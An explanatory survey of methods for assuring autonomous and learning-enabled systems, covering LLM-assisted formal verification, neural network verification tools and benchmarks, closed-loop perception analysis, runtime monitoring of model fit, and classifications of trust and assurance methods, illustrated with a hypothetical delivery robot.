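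Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's AI model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. The proofs cover 239 test programs, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They show that each program will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check on any input under 64 megabytes. This result holds within a model of a particular type of processor and operating system.

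OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, explains that the project used software to convert existing "fuzz tests" into specifications, so people didn't have to write a new one for each library. A fuzz test feeds a program huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether any makes it crash, and the proof checks the same thing for every input up to the size limit. The proofs came to about 180 million lines, and writing them exposed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed.

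"Does not crash" is a useful property because it applies to almost any program, but a library that never crashes can still give wrong answers. To prove that an implementation of the compression format zlib was correct, Claude needed a description of correct behaviour, which zlib's published standard already provided. No comparable standard defines a safe crossing for a delivery robot.

### Who writes the specification?

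Language models can also help translate requirements into temporal logic, which is slow and error-prone because engineers usually write them in ordinary language. Ferrando describes work by Cohen and Peled in which a language model drafts a monitor from a plain-English description and revises it after repeated checks. He still wants people to vet the results, because a small error in the formula can defeat its purpose. For example, □(button pressed → ◇ robot stopped) looks like a correct translation of "the robot stops when the operator presses the button", but a robot that stops an hour later also satisfies it.

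Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, collect examples of such errors. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in showing that experts are still necessary, but many of their examples come from published tests. In one test, researchers asked Claude to model how the program Etcd implements Raft, a method for keeping several computers in agreement. Claude returned more or less the model from the original Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. Across leading language models, such drafts scored nearly 100 per cent for correct syntax but about 46 per cent for matching the real code.

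A draft formalisation can also make a false statement provable. In another of their examples, a language model had to formalise the claim that if 3^*x* = 5, then 3^(*x*+2) = 51. The claim is false, because the right answer is 45. But the language model's version required *x* to be a whole number, and no whole number satisfies 3^*x* = 5. Since the condition could never be true, the formalised claim was trivially true. Likewise, a delivery robot that never crosses a road satisfies the requirement "whenever the robot crosses, the road is clear".

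Faulty drafts of a formal model can still help to find bugs. Tolmach and Klaus report that Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had the AI model Opus 5.5 formalise some of the company's software. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of code changes that fixed bugs. An engineer can confirm each bug in the real code, so flaws in the formal model matter less. If the checker finds no bugs, however, the result is only as reliable as the formal model and the specification.

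*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) treats language models as assistants whose draft specifications need independent checks. Among other things, engineers should check that a draft can be satisfied, that each part comes from a real requirement, and that it agrees with the system's observed behaviour. They can also put a known fault into the model, such as a robot that ignores every second car, and see whether the specification catches it, though this won't reveal a requirement that nobody thought of.

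## Proofs about neural networks and the systems that contain them

A model checker searches a finite set of states, but a neural network has far too many possible inputs to search one by one. A 32 by 32 pixel colour image contains 3,072 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so there are about 10^7,398 such images. Abstraction is also difficult. The numbers inside a network rarely have a clear meaning, so it is hard to tell which details an abstraction can safely leave out.

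To verify a neural network, an engineer chooses a set of inputs *X* and a set of acceptable outputs *Y*. Software then tries to prove that the network's output *N*(*x*) is in *Y* for every *x* in *X*. The input set is often a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each input variable, so one proof can cover infinitely many inputs. The software also looks for a counterexample, an input in *X* whose output is outside *Y*.

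### A network with two units

Many networks consist mostly of units called ReLUs. A ReLU computes a weighted sum *z* of its inputs, then outputs max(0, *z*), so it is either on and outputs *z*, or off and outputs 0.

Suppose a network with two ReLUs sets the delivery robot's speed from *d*, the free distance ahead in metres. The ReLUs compute *a* = max(0, *d* − 2) and *b* = max(0, *d* − 3), and the speed is *a* − *b* metres per second. Engineers want to prove that the speed never exceeds 1.2 when *d* is between 1 and 4.

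The quickest method is to calculate a range for each unit. Here *a* is between 0 and 2 and *b* is between 0 and 1, so the speed is at most 2 − 0 = 2. This bound is true but too loose to prove the property, because it combines *a* = 2, which requires *d* = 4, with *b* = 0, which requires *d* to be 3 or less.

Linear bounds are tighter because they are expressed in terms of *d*. Over this range, *a* is at most ⅔(*d* − 1) and *b* is at least ⅔(*d* − 3). Subtracting the second bound from the first cancels *d* and gives a maximum speed of 4/3, or about 1.33. That would prove a limit of 1.5, but not 1.2.

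For an exact answer, the software splits the problem according to which units are on:

- Both off (*d* from 1 to 2): the speed is 0.
- Only *a* on (*d* from 2 to 3): the speed is *d* − 2, which is at most 1.
- Both on (*d* from 3 to 4): the speed is (*d* − 2) − (*d* − 3) = 1.
- Only *b* on: this is impossible, because *d* would have to be both above 3 and below 2.

The maximum speed is therefore 1, and the property holds. But two units give four cases, and 300 units give 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, so modern tools calculate linear bounds first and split cases only where the bounds are too loose.

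### Reluplex and the aircraft networks

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, verified networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could handle. The networks came from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system advises an aircraft to turn left or right, weakly or strongly, or reports "clear of conflict". The original design used a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. A set of 45 neural networks could replace the table and take up less than 3 megabytes.

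Each network had 300 ReLUs and five inputs, which described the distance, directions and speeds of the two aircraft. Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but such tests can't rule out a wrong answer between the tested points.

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving linear inequalities. It temporarily lets a ReLU's input and output values violate the ReLU function, then repairs the violations one by one. It splits a ReLU into its on and off cases only after repairing it five times. After it had split about a tenth of the ReLUs, the bounds often determined whether each of the others was on or off.

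Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. Two required that the networks never output "clear of conflict" in certain situations with another aircraft directly ahead. Both held for all 42 networks tested, and the proofs took about 11 hours in total. Another property, which limited the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft was distant and much slower, took about 110 hours to prove for 41 networks, and the search timed out on four more.

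Two other results show that a counterexample can come from a fault in the network or from a property that is too strict. One network gave advice that disagreed with the original table. Simulations had also revealed this fault, and the researchers planned to retrain the network. A different property failed for 35 of the 36 networks tested because it had not allowed for their tendency to repeat their previous advice. The researchers decided that this behaviour was acceptable.

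Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, which means that it is among the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check. A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it. To show that finding one can be hard, they built logic puzzles out of ReLUs. For example, if *q*₁, *q*₂ and *q*₃ are each 0 or 1, then 1 − max(0, 1 − *q*₁ − *q*₂ − *q*₃) expresses "or", because it is 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. A method that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every such puzzle. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists, though tools can still be fast on particular networks.

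Reluplex used rounded arithmetic, so its proofs were not completely guaranteed to be correct. They also covered only the networks' advice, so they did not establish that aircraft following it would avoid each other.

### What tools could verify in 2026

The aircraft networks are now an easy test. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and property, each with a proof or a counterexample, under a limit of 116 seconds per combination.

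The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main competition, or 94 per cent. Nearly a third of those problems came from one set of sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters (adjustable numbers) each. Without that set, the winner's share was 91 per cent. The results varied widely between tasks:

| Task | Parameters | Inputs | Problems | Settled by the winner |
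|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision advice | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 100% |
| Photographs, VGG-16 network | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 100% |
| Small photographs, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 88.5% |
| Small photographs, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 80% |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | 45 | 80% |
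| Small photographs, vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 61.5% |

A network's size alone doesn't determine how hard it is to verify. The winner settled every problem for a network with 138 million parameters, but fewer than two-thirds of the problems for transformers with under 80,000. Transformers contain more complicated operations than ReLUs, which makes them harder to bound. For the traffic-sign networks, the tools found only counterexamples and proved none of the 45 properties.

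Most of the image tasks concern local robustness, which requires the network to give the same answer for every image in which no colour value differs from the original by more than a small amount. The share of tasks settled doesn't show how often networks are robust, partly because the people who proposed some of these tasks had removed the easiest cases.

Results for six networks trained to be provably robust are more informative. One of them classified 83.5 per cent of 10,000 small photographs correctly. For 66.0 per cent, α,β-CROWN proved that the answer stayed correct when every colour value could change by up to 2 levels out of 255. For a similar network trained to withstand changes of up to 8 levels, the figures were 57.2 and 35.5 per cent. Across all six networks, about 5 per cent of the checks had not finished after 1,000 seconds.

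### Can the verifiers be wrong?

Verification tools can themselves have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer and the fourth-placed tool gave 94. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none, although its developers built it in two months with Claude Code.

A false claim of proof is harder to detect than a false counterexample, which can be checked by running the network. On the vision transformer problems, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200, while the winner managed 123. The problem set excluded nearly all cases with counterexamples, so a tool that always answered "proved" would also have scored close to 100 per cent. ACT's result may be correct, but the competition can't confirm it. Ladner and colleagues eventually want to require tools to produce proofs that other software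 can check.

Rounding also remains a problem because many tools treat a network's arithmetic as exact, whereas computers round the result of each step. The same network can satisfy a property on one computer and narrowly violate it on another when its output is near the edge of the acceptable range.

### A camera in the loop

Most of these proofs concern a single output, but a vehicle's safety depends on a sequence of outputs. Each output affects how the vehicle moves, which changes the network's next input. Tools can already analyse some of these feedback loops when the network takes a few measured quantities as input. In one competition task, two tools settled all 80 problems about the stability of a small simulated drone controlled by a neural network. A second small network modelled the drone's physics.

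A camera makes this much harder because nobody has a formula for the exact image it will produce in each situation. Researchers have studied this problem with TaxiNet, a network that helps to steer an aircraft along a taxiway. It uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its angle relative to that line.

One solution is to replace the camera with a generator, a network trained to produce taxiway images. The generator in the 2026 competition takes the aircraft's position and angle, plus two numbers that vary the surroundings. Joining it to the steering network gives a single network with four inputs instead of thousands of pixels. In each of the 60 problems, tools had to prove or disprove that the steering output stayed close to that of a simpler linear model, which engineers could then use to analyse the aircraft's path. Nine tools settled all 60, with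 59 proofs and one counterexample. But these proofs cover only images that the generator can produce, so they don't cover a wet taxiway with reflections if the generator never produces one.

In *Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) replaced the camera and the vision network with an error model. They ran the network on a representative set of images and counted how often it gave each estimate for each true position. They used these frequencies as the transition probabilities of a small model that a probabilistic model checker could search. Because a limited set of images gives only approximate frequencies, they also calculated confidence intervals. In the model, the system was safer when it rejected suspicious images while running.

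Like the Markov chain for a coding agent, an error model does not account for anything outside the modelled state. Suppose TaxiNet misreads one image in 50, and three misreadings in a row take the aircraft off the taxiway. If the errors are independent, the chance of misreading three given consecutive images is 8 in a million. But glare can last for several images. If each misreading makes the next one 50 per cent likely, the chance rises to 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 1 in 200. A table of error rates for single images would be the same in both cases.

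Some of the same researchers developed a method that starts from the safety property and needs no error rates. Software analyses the system without the vision network and works out which sequences of estimates would keep the aircraft on the taxiway. In the simplified example, the assumption would be that the network never makes three misreadings in a row. The proof then holds for any vision network that satisfies the assumption. Engineers still have to find out whether TaxiNet satisfies it, but they now know which errors could take the aircraft off the taxiway.

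### Combining proofs with simulated tests

Engineers can also prove as much as possible about a system and test the rest. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents software that combines both kinds of evidence. Each component has a contract, which specifies what the component guarantees if certain assumptions hold. The evidence for a contract can be a proof, a set of simulated tests, or an assumption the engineer states openly.

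One of their examples is a car that must brake before it gets too close to the car in front. It measures the distance with radar, a laser and a camera, and uses the median of the three readings. The radar's manufacturer guarantees accurate readings if the car in front is wide enough, and the laser's manufacturer guarantees them if there is no rain or snow. The camera has no guarantee.

Vin and colleagues proved in the proof assistant Lean that if the radar and laser are both accurate to within half a metre, the median of the three sensor readings is too, whatever the camera reads. For example, if the true distance is 20 metres and the readings are 20.3, 19.8 and 55, the median is 20.3. Both guarantees applied in 35 per cent of the scenes, so the researchers could spend all the simulation time on the other 65 per cent.

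After eight hours of simulation, the software gave a lower bound of 94.59 per cent on the probability that the car keeps its distance. The same amount of testing on the whole system gave a bound of 91.55 per cent, which the combined method had passed within 15 minutes. In a second example, with a drone flying along a wall, the bounds were 99.81 and 99.61 per cent respectively.

ScenicProver combines separate pieces of evidence cautiously. If the distance readings are good enough on at least 96 per cent of trips and the brakes work on at least 99 per cent, the combined guarantee is only that both succeed on at least 95 per cent, because the failures might all fall on different trips. It multiplies the confidence levels, so two results that each have 99.9 per cent confidence give a combined result with about 99.8 per cent.

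These examples show that proofs can make testing more efficient, but they are weak evidence that such a car would be safe. A bound of 94.59 per cent still allows the car to get too close on more than one trip in 20. The sensor guarantees and the performance of the brakes were assumptions. The "camera" reading was the true distance with random noise added, so the example did not deal with images. Vin and colleagues leave the difference between simulation and reality to future work.

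### Similar pixels can have different meanings

Local robustness treats images as equivalent when their pixel values are close, but this is a poor measure of whether they show the same thing. Moving a camera slightly sideways can greatly change the colour values along every edge, although the scene is the same. One competition task deals with camera movement directly. The winner settled 99 per cent of the task's problems, but the movements were tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees.

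Conversely, images with similar pixel values can mean different things. Suppose the delivery robot's camera sees a person in dark clothes at night, and the person's colour values differ from the background by less than 8 levels out of 255. The set of images within 8 levels of this one then includes the same scene without the person. A network that provably gives the same answer for the whole set must be wrong about one of these two images, so robustness is a fault here.

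A more useful property would be "if a pedestrian is present, the network detects one", but nobody has a formal definition of which images contain a pedestrian. Salay and Czarnecki (2018) argue in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* that rules can only partly define such human categories, and that people also need examples to learn them. A set of training images can't replace the definition, because it is always incomplete and may contain few of the rare cases that matter most for safety.

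This conflicts with ISO 26262, a safety standard for the car industry, which assumes that engineers can specify each component's safety requirements completely. Salay and Czarnecki estimated how many of the standard's recommended methods still apply to machine learning, giving more weight to those it recommends most strongly. Without a specification, only about half of the verification and testing methods apply, even if people can read the model. With a specification but an unreadable model, 97 per cent of the testing methods apply but only 26 per cent of the verification methods. Anyone inspecting a readable model can also recognise a bad rule about pedestrians without a formal definition.

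Salay and Czarnecki think partial specifications can help. For example, engineers could require that a pedestrian detected in one video frame is also detected in the next, unless the pedestrian has left the picture or gone behind something. Software can check this on recorded video, but a network that never detected anyone would pass.

### What the guarantees assume

Even a correct proof about the right property applies to a real machine only if its assumptions hold for that machine. In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) catalogued 423 assumptions supporting 321 guarantees, drawn from 104 papers published from 2014 to 2024 on controlling, verifying and monitoring machines run by software.

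A guarantee about a model implies a guarantee about the real system only if every assumption connecting the model to the system is true. One such assumption is that there is no distribution shift, which the conformal thresholds described earlier also rely on.

The most common assumptions were about the mathematical model of the system. Safety was the most common guarantee, but it often held only if the system started in certain states. The papers often described assumptions about sensors and perception too vaguely. They rarely stated assumptions about neural networks, which is a serious gap because engineers can't test unstated assumptions.

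The papers contained about four assumptions each on average. If a proof depends on four assumptions, and each has an independent 95 per cent chance of being true in use, the chance that all four are true is about 81 per cent. Li and colleagues recommend that researchers state the starting conditions a guarantee needs, describe and test the limits of sensors and perception, be more precise about neural networks, and report uncertainty in a structured way.

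### How verification researchers respond

Many researchers in the field accept these criticisms. Zheng and colleagues agree that safety requirements are about objects and their movements rather than pixels, and that a proof about a network has practical value only when it is connected to a requirement on the whole system. They also consider large general-purpose models very difficult to verify directly.

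They propose separating the learned parts from the rest of the software. A vision network would convert each image into an explicit list of objects, with positions, uncertainties and an "unknown" option. Engineers would then prove properties of the software that uses this list. A monitor would watch the system in operation and switch to a simpler, verified controller if something went wrong. For the delivery robot, engineers could prove that it never enters a junction when the list includes an approaching car.

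This makes the proofs more relevant, but like the proofs about a rational agent's beliefs, they don't show that the list is correct. That requires a contract for the vision network, such as "misses at most one nearby car in 100,000 images". Because there is no formal definition of a car in an image, the evidence for the contract has to come from tests. By the same calculation as for road deaths, supporting it with 95 per cent confidence would take about 300,000 independent images of nearby cars with no misses.

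## Testing whether a model still fits the world

An assumption that engineers tested thoroughly before release can stop being true when a road gets a new surface, a wheel wears down, or traffic patterns change. Several kinds of evidence can then become wrong at once.

The delivery robot's model gives a 2 per cent chance of getting stuck on each attempt at a junction. The outcome-assessment score and the calculated 93.6 per cent chance of passing all three junctions both depend on that figure. If the real chance of getting stuck is 6 per cent, and the real chance of having to retry is 4 per cent instead of 8, the robot will pass all three only 82.4 per cent of the time. Both results are then too optimistic, and their agreement is not evidence that they are right, because both rely on the same wrong figure.

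Israelsen's 2017 survey uses "model checking" to mean testing whether a model fits the world, because even sound reasoning can't be trusted if the model behind it is flawed.

### A test on 100 attempts

Suppose the robot got stuck on six of 100 attempts last month, but the model predicts two. If the model is right, the chance of getting stuck exactly *k* times is C(100, *k*) × 0.02^*k* × 0.98^(100 − *k*), where C(100, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of 100. Summed over *k* from 6 to 100, this gives about a 1.5 per cent chance of getting stuck six or more times, so either the robot had an unlucky month or the model is wrong.

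The chance that the model is wrong also depends on how plausible the model was beforehand, so this result doesn't mean that the chance is 98.5 per cent. The records also don't establish that the true rate is 6 per cent, since the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 13 per cent.

A small record can also miss a serious change. If the true rate of getting stuck is 4 per cent, the robot no longer meets its requirement to deliver 90 per cent of parcels, but it has only about a 21 per cent chance of getting stuck six or more times in 100 attempts. With 500 attempts and an alarm at 18 cases, the chance of detecting the change rises to about 70 per cent, and the chance of a false alarm stays just above 1 per cent.

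### The surprise index

Counting one kind of event is easy, but a robot's observations usually combine many readings, and any exact combination is improbable. *An Approximation of Surprise Index as a Measure of Confidence* (Zagorecki, Kozniewski and Druzdzel, 2015) illustrates this with coin tosses. Any specific sequence of 20 tosses, including 20 heads, has a probability of about one in a million.

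The surprise index, which Habbema proposed in 1976, is the total probability, under the model, of all outcomes less probable than the one observed. A lower index means a more surprising observation. For the robot, two stuck attempts in 100 is the most likely result and gives an index of 0.73. Six stuck attempts give an index of about 0.004, because only results of seven or more are less probable.

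The definition works badly when outcomes are equally probable. Every sequence of coin tosses has an index of 0, since none is less probable than another, but 0 also indicates the greatest possible surprise. Including equally probable outcomes in the total would give every sequence an index of 1. Warren Weaver's older index of the same name avoids the problem in another way. It divides the sum of all the squared probabilities by the probability of the observed outcome, as Cook (2024) explains in *A surprising result about surprise index*. Equally likely outcomes then all score 1, and higher scores mean more surprise. Six stuck attempts would score about 18.

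Habbema's index is also slow to compute, because software has to go through every combination of readings, and these multiply as fast as the states in model checking. Zagorecki and colleagues propose a shortcut:

1. Use the model to generate many random cases.
2. Calculate the logarithm of each case's probability under the model.
3. Find the mean and standard deviation of these logarithms.
4. Fit a normal curve with that mean and standard deviation, and find the share of the curve below the logarithm for the real observation.

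If the mean is −20 and the standard deviation is 3, a real observation with a value of −26 is two standard deviations below the mean, so the index is about 0.023. The normal curve is a reasonable guess because a case's probability is the product of many factors. Its logarithm is therefore a sum of many terms, and such sums are often roughly normal.

Zagorecki and colleagues give no figures for the accuracy of this approximation. The approximation may be least accurate for very surprising observations, which matter most, because sums often depart from the normal curve at the extremes. Counting the generated cases that are less probable than the real one would avoid assuming a normal curve. A thousand cases would be enough to estimate an index near 0.05, but too few for one near a millionth.

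### Comparing the model with a simple rival

A low surprise index doesn't show whether another model would explain the observation better. Laskey (2013), in *Conflict and Surprise*, instead compares the current model with a rival. Building a full alternative for everything that might go wrong would defeat the purpose of using a simple model, so Laskey uses a "straw model" as the rival. The straw model only has to be easy to compute and likely to fit better than the current model when the current model fails, even if nobody believes it.

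For the delivery robot, engineers might choose in advance a rival with a 5 per cent chance of getting stuck. The likelihood ratio compares how probable the records are under each model:

(0.05 / 0.02)⁶ × (0.95 / 0.98)⁹⁴ ≈ 13.

The rival model fits the six stuck attempts and 94 others about 13 times better than the current model does. Laskey proved that if the current model is right, the chance that a rival fits more than 2^*K* times better is less than 2^(−*K*), because the rival's probabilities can't add up to more than 1. For example, the observations that the rival makes more than 16 times as probable as the current model does must have a total probability of less than 1/16 under the current model.

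This limit holds for any rival model, provided engineers choose it before they see the data. Once they have seen the data, they can always invent a model that predicts exactly what happened.

Laskey also discusses an indicator by Jensen and colleagues, in which the rival model treats all readings as unrelated. Suppose a robot's camera and radar each report a car 20 per cent of the time, and under the current model the camera reports a car while the radar doesn't 1 per cent of the time. If the readings were unrelated, this would happen 0.2 × 0.8 = 16 per cent of the time. When it happens, the rival fits 16 times better, which suggests that the combination doesn't match any situation the current model describes well. A small advantage for the rival is only weak evidence against the current model. In one of Laskey's examples, the rival fits better 55 per cent of the time even though the current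 model is right.

A high ratio is a reason to investigate, but it does not prove that the robot's model has stopped applying. If engineers thought there was a 1 per cent chance that it had, a ratio of 13 would raise that to about 12 per cent, assuming that the rival describes the failure fairly well. *A Probabilistic Reasoning Environment* (2013), another of Laskey's papers, suggests looking for the part of the model responsible. A part is suspect if changing it would greatly reduce the conflict with the data.

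Observations may also conflict with a correct model because a rare event has occurred. Suppose the model includes burst water mains, which are very unlikely but often leave the robot stuck. If the robot gets stuck repeatedly and its camera then shows water on the road, a burst main explains both observations and the conflict shrinks, whereas a dry road would leave the conflict in place.

### False alarms from repeated tests

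These calculations apply to a single test, but a monitor may run one every second. If each test has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and the tests are independent, 20 tests have a 64 per cent chance of producing at least one false alarm. Large fleets have the same problem. If 200 robots each take the monthly test on 100 attempts, about three will fail each month even if the model is exactly right.

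One way to reduce false alarms is to set a stricter threshold. Allowing each test a 0.05 per cent risk of a false alarm keeps the total risk over 100 tests below 5 per cent, but the monitor will then miss more real changes.

A running likelihood ratio handles repetition better. If the current model is right, each new attempt multiplies the ratio by a factor that averages 1, as in a fair bet. A gambler who starts with £1 and makes only fair bets, without borrowing, has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching £20. So if the alarm sounds when the ratio reaches 20, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5 per cent, however long the monitor runs. The robot's ratio of 13 is too low to trigger the alarm, but it would rise to about 33 if the robot got stuck on the next attempt too.

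### Surprises that trigger a new forecast

A false alarm does less harm if it only causes the robot to recalculate its chances of success. *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023) uses the surprise index to trigger this recalculation. The software first simulates the task, stores its predictions for each step and reports an outcome-assessment score. During the task, it computes the surprise index of each monitored quantity. If the lowest index falls to the threshold, it simulates the rest of the task from the robot's current position and reports a new score.

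The method was tested on a simulated robot that had to deliver cargo to one of three places on a 50 by 50 grid. Hitting too many craters broke the robot, and dust made its movements less predictable. The robot could see 10 squares in every direction, and the software monitored how many craters and dust zones were in view, with a threshold of 0.05. In some trials, all the obstacles moved without warning after 10 steps.

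The researchers compared three ways for the robot to choose a destination, testing each with 100 attempts in each setting. The robot chose at random, chose the place with the best initial score, or started with the best-scoring place but could change its choice after a surprise. When the obstacles stayed still, using the scores led to significantly more deliveries than choosing at random, and reassessment made no difference. When the obstacles moved, the robot made significantly more deliveries with reassessment than with either of the other methods.

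In a second experiment, obstacles appeared or disappeared twice during the task. The robot's confidence fell when the task became harder and rose when it became easier. An operator therefore shouldn't treat every surprise as a warning, because some changes may make the task easier.

The experimental conditions favoured the method because the robot's model exactly matched the simulated world, except for obstacles the robot had not yet seen. Once it saw them, its new forecast modelled their effects accurately. A real robot that gets stuck three times as often as its model predicts could notice the surprise, simulate again with the same 2 per cent chance of getting stuck, and report the same false confidence. The study supports reassessing, but it didn't test reassessment at fixed intervals, so it doesn't show that surprise is the best trigger.

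The later paper *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* extends the tests to a real robot and examines how different thresholds affect accuracy and the amount of computation needed. It also proposes the lowest surprise index as a measure of model quality. This measure can be used to calculate the model-validity factor of FaMSeC, the set of self-confidence scores described earlier.

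### Repairing the model or the data

Israelsen describes model repair and data repair as responses to a model that doesn't match the data. But in *Trusted Machine Learning for Probabilistic Models*, by Ghosh, Lincoln and colleagues, software repairs a learned model that violates a required property.

Their example is a car that comes up behind a slower one. They learned a Markov chain with seven states from simulated drives, then used the model checker PRISM to test three properties:

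- The car must eventually change lanes or slow down with a probability above 0.99. The learned model already satisfied this.
- The car must eventually slow down with a probability above 0.8. The learned model gave only 0.18. Model repair looks for the smallest changes to the transition probabilities that satisfy the property, and here it found adjustments of 0.36 and 0.06.
- The car must slow down with a probability below 0.1. No permitted adjustment achieved this, so the researchers used data repair, which removes as little training data as possible and learns the model again. The new model satisfied the property.

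Model repair makes sense when the probabilities describe the car's own choices, because engineers can change how the car behaves. It would be a mistake when the probabilities describe the world. For example, if engineers lowered the delivery robot's chance of getting stuck from 6 to 3 per cent in the model, the model would satisfy the delivery requirement, but real robots would get stuck as often as before.

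Data repair carries the same risk. Suppose the robot's 100 attempts include 90 passes, four retries and six in which it got stuck. Removing three of the stuck cases would raise the calculated chance of passing three junctions above 90 per cent. Ghosh and colleagues intend the method for corrupt data, and users can protect records they know to be reliable. But the software selects records because removing them helps the model satisfy the property, so someone has to check separately that those records are wrong.

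*Model, Data and Reward Repair*, by Ghosh, Jha and colleagues, adds a third method, changing the rewards so that the best policy obeys a rule. For the delivery robot whose best policy was to cross in front of cars, raising the collision penalty from 1,000 points to more than 2,000 would make waiting better. The higher penalty changes what the robot does, but the calculation still relies on the assumed collision rate of one in 2,000.

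### Monitoring the assumptions of a proof

A system can check some assumptions directly while it runs. Laskey suggested attaching "rebuttals" to each part of a model, meaning conditions under which that part no longer applies. For the delivery robot, "snow on the road" might be a rebuttal to the braking model. If a sensor detects snow, the robot can detect that the braking model no longer applies without waiting for a run of surprising stops.

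Li and colleagues, who catalogued the assumptions behind proofs about machines, note growing interest in monitoring those assumptions. How quickly a monitor can detect a violation depends on the assumption. If a proof assumes that no car approaches faster than 15 metres per second, one reliable reading of 17 shows that the proof no longer applies, and the robot can stop and call the operator. Testing the assumption that the data have not shifted takes many observations. By the time the monitor has enough, the robot may have made many trips without the guarantees that depend on this assumption, such as those of conformal thresholds. Ferrando points to newer monitors that allow for shifted data when calculating their uncertainty.

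A broken assumption doesn't always lead to failure, so a robot that stopped every time could be useless. *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking* (Cao, Gautam and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to estimate how much each violation matters. Designers list the assumptions behind the robot's decision-making software and write a checker for each. As the robot works, it records the checkers' results and its own progress, and compares them with past attempts to predict how well it will do. The researchers tested this on two simulated robots navigating and a real one arranging blocks on a table. They report accurate predictions, including when they altered the surroundings or the robot's hardware partway through a task.

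Cao and colleagues acknowledge that writing the checkers takes effort that could have gone into improving the robot. The predictions can also be wrong, so *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment* (Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, 2023) adds a second assessment of whether the first is correct.

### What the measurements leave out

These tests detect only changes that affect what they measure. The software in Conlon and colleagues' experiment counted the craters in view but did not compare their positions with the map. If three craters moved from beside the robot's path onto it, the count would stay the same and nothing would trigger a new forecast.

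Totals can also hide changes. If the delivery robot gets stuck on two of 100 attempts, the total matches its model exactly, even if both failures happened on the only two icy mornings of the month. A test that separated icy trips from dry ones might reveal the problem, but only if someone had recorded which trips were icy.

Errors that affect the model and the test equally are the hardest to find. Suppose the robot's vision system misses one car in ten. Engineers use its records to build a traffic model with 40 cars an hour at a junction, when the real number is about 44. Next month the robot again records about 40 an hour, so the model passes every test. To find the error, engineers need a separate measurement, such as a count from a roadside camera.

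## What surveys of assurance methods have found

Researchers in robotics, machine learning and human factors often work on assurance without realising that other fields are working on the same problem. Israelsen and Ahmed give this as a major reason for their 2018 survey. Other authors have also classified the methods, and their categories depend on whether they are writing for people who study users, train models or buy equipment.

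### Did anyone measure trust?

Israelsen began the 2017 survey with research on trust between people, then moved on to trust in machines, "interpretable" and "explainable" models, and finally technical methods whose inventors had not considered trust. Israelsen chose the technical fields partly because of an interest in unmanned vehicles, and does not claim that the survey is complete.

Israelsen sorted this work by two questions. Did the researchers use a model of human trust and collect data from users? And did they design a feature to influence trust, or study one that influenced it by accident? A confidence display is designed to influence trust, whereas worn tyres can make a robot look unsafe without anyone intending it. The answers give four quadrants:

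- Trust measured, influence accidental. In one experiment, people who ran a simulated pasteurising plant could learn to trust an unreliable system if it behaved consistently.
- Trust measured, influence designed. In another, a robot projected its intended path onto the floor, and people rated it as more predictable and reliable.
- Trust not measured, influence designed. Performance prediction, interpretable models, visualisation and model checking are all here, along with explanations, formal methods and ways to involve people in a machine's learning.
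- Trust not measured, influence accidental. This includes work on safe learning, which can make a robot more trustworthy even if its inventors were not thinking about users' trust.

Israelsen uses "model checking" mostly to mean tests of model fit, but the formal methods in the same quadrant include proofs about a system's behaviour. According to the survey, engineers had provided what they thought users needed, and nobody had tested any of the methods in this quadrant by asking users whether their trust had changed.

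The warning was useful, but the sorting is not entirely consistent. The experiment that compared decision tables, trees and rules is in this quadrant even though it tested people, presumably because it measured their understanding rather than their trust. An early version of the self-confidence scores later called FaMSeC is in a quadrant for measured trust, although nobody had yet tested it on users. Conlon and colleagues' experiment with robot confidence reports has since provided some of the missing evidence from users.

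### How deeply is the method built in?

In 2018, Israelsen and Ahmed replaced the quadrants with a different question: how much does the system depend on the assurance to do its job? They sorted the methods into seven classes, from the most built-in to the least:

1. Value alignment: the system pursues what its user wants, for example by learning the user's preferences.
2. Interpretable models and processes: the user can read the model or procedure that the system follows.
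3. Human-like behaviour: the system communicates through gestures, speech or movements that people readily understand.
4. User interaction: a person contributes to the task, for example by telling a robot where they last saw its target.
5. Self-assessment: the system estimates its own limits or simplifies its reasoning into an explanation.
6. Information visualisation: a display presents processed results, such as a planned path.
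7. User assessment: the user forms a judgement from raw readings or by watching the system work.

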